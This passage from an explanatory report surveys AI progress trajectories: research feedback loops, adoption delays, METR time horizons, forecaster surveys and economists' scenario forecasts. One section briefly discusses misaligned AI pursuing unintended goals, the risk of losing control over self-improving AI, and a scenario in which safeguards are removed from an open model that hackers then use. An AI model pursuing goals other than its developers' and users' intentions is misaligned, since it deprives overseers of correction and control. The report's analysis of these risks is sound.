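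Modest changes to the inputs could reverse this conclusion. One estimate cited in the paper is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The 9% gain per point is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight was worth 19%. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's nine authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

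Weak links affect AI research too. If training an AI system needs two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can't fall below the cost of the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the part holding it back. Experiments could be that part, because extra ideas from AI would help little if there weren't enough chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

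AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. Several researchers had observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) then compared an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. A robot that clears the lower branches in an hour saves a lot of work that day, but it may not reach any of the higher apples.

Even if AI progress kept accelerating, the acceleration might be confined to certain fields. The feedback needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a task where success can be tested quickly and clearly. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in such areas, including software and mathematics, than across the economy. AI could solve old mathematical problems every week while care homes ran much as they do now. Skills might still spread to other fields, for example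 if AI doing AI research found a way for systems to learn from far fewer examples.

We can't tell from the current pace of progress whether this kind of feedback has taken hold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses another model to show that AI can improve quickly without any self-amplification, for instance because research was already very productive. Self-amplification can also begin before any acceleration is visible. And if AI companies share improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even when no single company is. So two trajectories might look the same for a year or more and then diverge.

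If the paths did separate, people on the faster one would have less time to adjust. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the costs of losing and changing jobs may rise with the speed of change, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing workers. Courts and regulators could also fall behind. But AI research depends on the society around it too. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist.

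### Whether institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's impact will be slow even if AI research isn't. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe innovation, the development of products that use AI methods, as a step between the invention of those methods and their diffusion. Organisations, social norms and laws may then have to change before use becomes widespread. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful.

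Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and risks come mostly from using AI. Their evidence includes a review of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting who might commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, since it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it may meet. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the medical records company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

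Some knowledge also comes only from trying things in the real world. Self-driving cars improved as they drove in more places and collected more data, but this took over two decades because each step had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in areas such as medicine and economic policy, where they think societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people.

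The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will set the pace of adoption. A hospital starts using a sepsis tool only after long meetings, a contract and staff training, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without anyone's approval. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own systems, so few of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply inside them. The group suggests that once these companies have superintelligent AI, they could use it to help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

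This reply is convincing for delays that are mainly office work. Capable agents could connect an AI system to a hospital's records, prepare the application for approval and answer the staff's questions. But they couldn't find out any sooner whether patients are alive five years after a treatment, although they might find an earlier sign that predicts survival.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so future AI may also need far less data than today's. But if a car learned to drive in twenty hours, its developers would still have to show that it was safe. Fatal crashes are rare, so it takes a very large number of miles of driving to show that a car causes fewer than human drivers do.

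Other delays are deliberate. A planning inquiry lets neighbours object to a building, and AI that bypassed it would save time by taking away their say. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who imagine AGI as a solvent that dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress. Some of those institutions provide protections that people want to keep.

It is hard to say how long the delays would last. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. At least part of this 69-year gap comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. The gap doesn't measure how long adoption would take, although Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey told respondents to think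 about whether machines could do each occupation, not whether anyone would adopt them.

Slow change in the early years wouldn't settle whether AI is a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

### Who controls AI, and whether it does as intended

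AI can make a country richer while making most of its people poorer. Suppose it doubles output from 100 to 200 while workers' share falls from 60% to 25%. Workers' income drops from 60 to 50, and the owners of capital get the other 150. A 10% tax on the owners' income, paid out to workers, would raise the workers' total to 65, more than they had before. Jones notes that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount to redistribute. Whether redistribution happened would depend on who held political power, and AI could change that too.

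*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, treats control of AI as separate from the speed of progress. Its five scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. In "Big AI", a few companies run capable AI agents that greatly raise productivity. In one ending, digital workers drive growth while labour and ethics are left behind. In the other, the companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

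Spreading control more widely has dangers of its own. In another scenario, AI progress levels off and many organisations build on models that anyone can download. In one ending, a calm period follows and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful free model, and hackers use it against small companies and local governments. Nobody can withdraw the model because copies have already spread everywhere. The AI is also more capable in the bad ending, where the leading company's largest training run succeeds, than in the good one, where it disappoints, so the difference between the endings isn't due to control alone.

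Feedback in AI research would make control matter more. If research ran twelve times as fast, a company's six-month lead would equal six years of progress at today's pace. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between AI developers could then become large differences in power between companies and between countries. They add that political elites might use a temporary advantage to take over institutions.

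AI's effect on life also depends on whether it follows its developers' and users' intentions. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues other goals. Greater capability makes an aligned system more useful and a misaligned one more dangerous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors could bring enormous good in science and healthcare, but might also increase the risk of people losing control of it. If capability rose suddenly, developers would have less time to notice and correct a fault.

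Even if AI always did what its operators wanted, power could still become concentrated. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A government with enough of these AI systems would need far fewer of them. The same systems could also run excellent hospitals, so people might live longer while having less say in how they are governed.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit the risks of advanced AI by keeping control over it, without solving alignment first. They care less about AI's intelligence than about its power to change its surroundings, which people can restrict. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become so capable that predictions about what it can't do will no longer hold, and considers control without alignment insufficient. Slow diffusion would help whichever view is right, because people could discover failures while few depended on the system.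 It would offer much less protection against a failure inside an AI company, where staff already use the newest models.

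## How likely is each trajectory?

Forecasters can't observe the probability that AI will follow a particular path, so they infer it from other evidence. Some extend trends in test results or estimate when there will be enough computing power for advanced AI. Others collect people's judgements through surveys and forecasting websites, or look for investors' expectations in interest rates. Most of these methods estimate when AI will have some ability, so forecasters need further assumptions to work out the probability of a trajectory.

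### Extending a measured trend

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

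According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. If a month-long task takes 160 working hours, or 9,600 minutes, the horizon has to double about five times to reach it:

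log₂(9,600 / 320) = log₂(30) ≈ 4.9

This takes about 20 months with a doubling every four months, and about 34 months with one every seven. The starting value is also uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

| Starting horizon | Month-long tasks, doubling every 4 months | Month-long tasks, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 729 minutes | February 2027 | January 2028 |
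| 320 minutes | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 170 minutes | November 2027 | April 2029 |

The two dates are 15 months apart when calculated from the central value. For tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours), the gap grows to more than two years. A doubling time of seven months fits METR's data for the whole period since 2019, and four months is close to the 131 days METR finds for the period since 2023. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in February 2027.

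So far, progress has been at least as fast as the four-month assumption. If the time horizon had doubled every four months from Opus 4.5, it would have reached 16 hours in June 2026. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because the newest models fail at too few of them.

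The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR later corrected a mistake in the analysis, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That would delay the dates in the table by only one or two months.

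A larger problem is that METR's tasks are all software tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, AI models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. GPT-4o, released that quarter, had a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take people only six to nine minutes. Part of the difference arises because workers only had to find the output minimally sufficient for it to count as a success. Mertens and colleagues also chose tasks that language models could plausibly do.

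AI started from a higher level on these text-based tasks but improved more gradually. Mertens and colleagues found little evidence of the sudden jumps in ability across office work that a forecaster who looked only at software might expect. Success on the 90-minute tasks had passed 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect models to do most text-based tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

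METR can estimate time horizons in other fields when only overall success rates are available. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that, on its own tasks, these estimates differ from the full method's by less than a factor of two. An error of that size would move a forecast date by up to one doubling time.

A trend can change even when it has been measured well. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the recent fast growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) will take up a sizable part of AI companies' computing budgets. A company can expand a small part of its budget much faster than the whole, but it can't keep doing so once that part is sizable.

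The trend also doesn't show what time horizon would count as human-level AI. One possible standard is succeeding at least half the time on tasks of any length, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* questions whether AI would ever meet it, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer and harder. Forecasters therefore have to choose a threshold, and that choice can affect the forecast as much as the trend does.

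The AI Futures Project had to make this choice when it forecast an "automated coder", an AI able to take over all the coding at an AI company. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or eleven months if it doubles every seven. The group admits that METR's trend has flaws but considers it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

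### Computing power and automated research

Other forecasters estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need and when developers will have it. Because they are unsure how much it would need, they give each possible amount a probability. The chance that advanced AI arrives by a certain year is then the chance that the computing power available that year is enough.

Suppose transformative AI needs between a thousand and a million times as much effective compute as today's largest systems, with each tenfold step equally likely. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it reaches the bottom of this range in three years and the top in six, so the chance of transformative AI within five years is 67%. If it grows threefold a year, it takes more than six years to reach even the bottom of the range, so the five-year chance is zero. Nobody has built such a system, so there is little evidence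 for the range.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, the measured relationships between computing power and model performance. An earlier model by Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with biology instead. With Epoch's default inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median date of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The defaults extended past trends and did not represent the overall view of Epoch's staff, so 2036 was not Epoch's own forecast.

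Progress could also be faster than any such projection if AI speeds up AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would soon triple in speed, so that two years brought as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes this pilot study, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the medians as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

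In the same report, forecasters gave a threefold acceleration an 18% chance, assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These were presumably the superforecasters, since 18% is lower than the experts' original answer. So even if AI can do month-long tasks by the dates above, these forecasters would still consider a threefold acceleration unlikely. There were so few participants, though, that replacing two or three of them could have changed either median a lot.

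### Asking researchers

Survey respondents can consider evidence that no trend or model includes, but their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the organisation AI Impacts. They asked some respondents when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labor", defined as machines being able to do the same for every occupation.

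The dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues found this gap surprising and could not explain it, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks and the two dates should be close. Their 2016 and 2022 surveys had also shown gaps of more than sixty years. At a probability of 10%, the gap was much smaller, with dates of 2027 and 2037.

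The questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Before giving dates for all jobs, respondents asked about occupations estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to give later dates for all jobs. The instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption appeared only in the task version.

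The forecasts also depended on the form of answer requested. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The survey's date of 2047 comes from fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. It is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%, not the median respondent's date.

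Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations. The 2116 date for occupations therefore seems to reflect how the question was asked more than a firm expectation about technology.

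### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so it can track how their views change. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expected that agreement to come by 2050.

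The second answer is conditional on agreement before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The experts also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become overall chances of about 20% and 60%. These figures are rough because the medians multiplied may come from different people.

LEAP's standard for AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work. A system could beat most good lawyers without beating the best, so the two definitions could be met at different times.

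The experts expected slower progress than METR's trend implies. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. A doubling every seven months would raise it to eight hours by September 2027, but the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

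LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities were by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which would leave 49% for moderate progress.

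But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 23% for the rapid scenario. An expert who expects the whole panel to agree whatever happens would give the same answer if they thought rapid progress had a 23% probability. The published averages don't show which of these the respondents had in mind. After critics pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute reworded its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to give the figures as expected shares of panelists.

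"Slow" also covers a wide range. Even in that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. But panelists must pick one of the three scenarios, so someone who expects AI to stall completely would also choose "slow". Mythos Preview's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is at least 16 hours, so AI may already meet the coding part of the slow scenario. However, those tasks are not the same as freelance jobs, and the scenario also includes household robots.

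In 2026, LEAP again asked its panelists how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 panelists who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. This suggests they might now expect more panelists to choose rapid progress, although AI's impact depends on more than its capabilities.

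### Forecasting platforms

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can predict when an event will happen and change their prediction as news comes in. Each question has fixed criteria for deciding when the event has happened. In July 2026, Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

These criteria make the questions easier to settle, but they may not describe the events people care about. The weaker system has to pass a Turing test (whether people can tell it from a human in conversation), do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a complicated model car. A system could do most office work and still not meet the stronger system's criteria because nobody had connected it to a good enough robot. According to Sarma and colleagues,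 estimates of this kind have fallen from about 50 years to about five years from 2025, even when they include robotics.

Frequent updates help a forecasting platform take account of new models, but its users will have to wait years to find out whether their forecasts were right. The long wait also affects prediction markets, where people bet money. Someone who thinks a contract on AGI by 2040 is mispriced may have to tie up money until then to profit, so the mispricing can persist.

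### Interest rates and investment

Interest rates might show what investors expect, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is:

r = ρ + η × g

Here g is expected growth in consumption, ρ is impatience, and η is the preference for steady consumption, as in Korinek and Suh's growth formula. With their values of 4% for ρ and 2 for η, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 8%, and growth of 18% implies 40%. Safe government bonds normally pay far less than 8%, so the formula predicts the level of rates poorly, and its supporters would instead look for a large rise in rates.

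But a modest probability of a boom would be hard to detect from interest rates. People would be rich in a boom, so money from a bond would be worth little to them then, and the bond's price depends almost entirely on the futures without a boom. In a calculation with the same values, a 20% chance that 18% growth starts now and lasts ten years raises the ten-year interest rate by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 32 points if the boom were certain. Heavy government borrowing might also explain a 2-point rise. The absence of a very large rise is therefore evidence that investors are not confident of a boom, but it is not evidence against their giving it a 20% chance.

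It is also hard to tell from interest rates whether people expect a boom or a catastrophe, because both expectations would push rates up. People who expected to die soon would have little reason to save. Workers who expected AI to destroy their wages might save more, which would push rates down. Investors may also not have thought much about advanced AI.

AI investment seems to point the other way. Sarma and colleagues consider it useful evidence because it reflects informed bets by people who stand to lose money. But an investor who expects to make 20 times the stake if AGI arrives, and to lose everything otherwise, breaks even on average if the probability of AGI is 5%. Data centres can also pay for themselves by running ordinary AI products. Large investment therefore shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but not that they think AGI is likely.

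### The newest estimates

| Source and date | What has to happen | Conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Assumes this happens before 2100, which has an 80% chance | Median 2050 (superforecasters 2047) |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | Panelists choose the scenario that best matches the end of 2030 | Capabilities only, not adoption | Expected shares: slow 28%, moderate 49% (by subtraction), rapid 23% |
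| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a Turing test and a video game | Fixed criteria | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Fixed criteria | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Strong AGI arrives | Personal medians; coding progress in early 2026 was faster than the group expected | 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland and Larsen) |
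| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Feasibility, not adoption; no major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Feasibility, not adoption | 50% by 2116 |

The AI Impacts figures are the oldest, dating from 2023. That year's GPT-4 versions have a 50% horizon of less than four minutes on METR's tasks, about a ninetieth of Opus 4.5's. Respondents' date for AI being able to do all tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, so the same researchers might well give earlier dates today.

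Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models have all shifted towards earlier dates. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent, but the methods are only partly independent. LEAP asks its panelists about METR's results, the AI Futures Project relies on those results, and users of forecasting platforms can read the work of all three groups. If METR's trend is misleading, several of these estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

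A median also doesn't show how much experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the variation in LEAP's forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Each accounts for about half, so even the experts whose dates match the median are far from sure of them.

### From a date to a trajectory

Two people can agree on a median date of 2050 for AGI but disagree about the chance of AGI by 2035, which one might put at 20% and the other at 2%. A government preparing for rapid progress by 2035 would need an estimate of that chance, which can't be worked out from the median alone.

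People can also agree about near-term progress but give very different dates for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone may give a late date because they expect slow improvement on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. It describes the second reason as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil's late date therefore doesn't imply that he expects slow benchmark progress.

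Grace and colleagues also asked how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically once machines could do every task. The median answer was a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within 30. Given the survey's 50% chance of such machines by 2047, the chance that they arrive by then and a dramatic speed-up follows within two years would be only about 10%.

A survey can avoid some of these steps by asking for the probability of each trajectory. Karger and colleagues asked economists, who on average gave moderate progress by 2030 a 47% chance and rapid progress a 14% chance.

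## What do forecasters expect under slow, moderate and rapid progress?

The economists assigned the remaining 39% probability to slow progress. Karger and colleagues also asked them how each kind of progress would affect the US economy. Because the same economists gave both the probabilities and the expected effects, a reader can vary either one and see how much the overall forecast changes.

### Who took part

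Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists, AI company staff and AI policy researchers. Only 147 of them, or 3%, finished the survey. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, and mostly combined the last two groups as "AI experts". Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the US public also took part.

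The researchers found economists through publications on AI, growth or technology, through conferences on AI and the economy, and through the 100 top-ranked economics institutions. They also invited Nobel laureates and other prominent economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The company staff came from developers of leading AI models and well-funded start-ups, and the policy researchers came from US think tanks.

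The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers also promised prizes for the best written explanations, which rewarded careful reasoning but not accuracy.

The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This changed some results, lowering economists' median forecast of growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and their forecast of labour force participation in 2050 from 58% to 55%.

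### What AI can do in each scenario

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI can use it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional can.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews of the literature as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs that quickly improve solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research done in months, weeks or days |
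| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | Better than any freelance engineer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Working alone | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Business projects lasting several days | Running a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
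| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and do the full range of factory tasks |

AI could fit the rapid scenario for software and the slow one for robots, so respondents had to judge which scenario fit best overall. They estimated the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice among a panel of experts at the end of 2030. The question's wording avoids the ambiguity in LEAP's first survey.

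| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The averages for economists and AI experts are almost the same, but people within each group disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a chance of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Respondents saw LEAP's preliminary averages in the question, including 48% for moderate progress and 22% for rapid. This may have influenced the economists' average of 47% for moderate progress, though they gave rapid progress a much lower probability than the one they saw.

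### The forecasts

Respondents gave an unconditional (overall) forecast, then one for each scenario. These are the economists' medians. Life satisfaction is the average rating people give their own lives on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Economists' median | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
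| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Life satisfaction, 2030 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Life satisfaction, 2050 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

For comparison, economic growth averaged 2.4% over the five years before the survey's forecast period, and labor force participation was 62.6% in January 2025. The richest 10% of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023, and life satisfaction was 6.72.

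The other groups expected changes in the same direction. Each cell below shows the overall median followed by the median under rapid progress.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.4% / 3.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 3.0% / 5.3% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 2.8% / 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.1% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 60.6% |
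| Participation, 2050 | 60.0% / 54.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |
| Top 10% wealth share, 2030 | 72.9% / 75.0% | 72.1% / 74.4% | 72.0% / 75.0% |
| Top 10% wealth share, 2050 | 75.0% / 80.0% | 74.5% / 75.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

Nearly all the life satisfaction forecasts were between 6.4 and 6.8, across groups and scenarios. The exception was the superforecasters' forecast for 2050, which was 7.0 under all three scenarios. Economists expected that in 2050 the median household would earn $100,000 a year under rapid progress, about $8,000 more than under slow progress, but that people would be slightly less satisfied with their lives than under slow progress.

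The changes forecast under rapid progress are large but have precedents in American history. Karger and colleagues point out that the US last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and that the richest 10% last held 80% of wealth in 1939. Labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

AI accounts for only part of the expected fall in labour force participation, since the population is also ageing. Even under slow progress, economists expected participation to fall from 62% in early 2026 to 59.2% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute the further 4.2-point fall under rapid progress to AI, and estimate that it equals around 10 million people. Strictly, this is the difference between rapid and slow AI progress, and they accept that the two scenarios might differ in other ways too.

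The economists' median overall forecast of 2.5% growth is close to past growth, but it can still include a substantial effect from AI, because many forecasters expect growth to slow down. The two long-run projections that Karger and colleagues use for comparison are 1.3% and 1.6% for the late 2040s, about a percentage point below the economists' median. One economist expected AI to add about two percentage points to growth by 2030 while ageing, climate change and political instability pulled it down.

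The economists' answers about adoption help explain why they expected only modest growth under rapid progress. They forecast that workers would use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030, even though in this scenario AI could by then do most tasks better than people. That figure leaves out work that AI does without a worker involved, so it may understate how much firms would use AI. The most common reason the economists gave for modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread, and they also mentioned shortages of energy and chips.

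### Changing the probabilities and the effects

Weighting the economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by their average scenario probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

This matches the economists' overall median. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28%, with the other two probabilities cut in proportion, the average would rise by only about 0.14 percentage points. It would rise by the same amount if the probabilities stayed the same but economists expected 4.3% growth under rapid progress instead of 3.3%.

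| Chance of rapid progress | Growth under rapid progress | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (survey) | 3.3% (survey) | 2.5% |
| 28% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 14% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 28% | 18% | 6.7% |

The 18% is the long-run growth rate that Korinek and Suh calculated for full automation. It is not realistic for a period that began in 2025, and is used here only to see how the average responds. If rapid progress means 18% growth, doubling its probability adds 2.2 points to the average, about 16 times as much as with the economists' own figure. The probability matters a lot only to someone who thinks rapid progress would transform growth. Someone who accepts the economists' 3.3% would raise their growth forecast by less than a point even if they became certain of rapid progress.

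LEAP's economists provide a rough check on this calculation. In February 2026, LEAP gave its panel a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey. The overall median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both groups of economists. For the late 2040s, LEAP's economists expected 3.0% growth, compared with 2.5% in the original group, but they also expected about half a percentage point more growth in every scenario.

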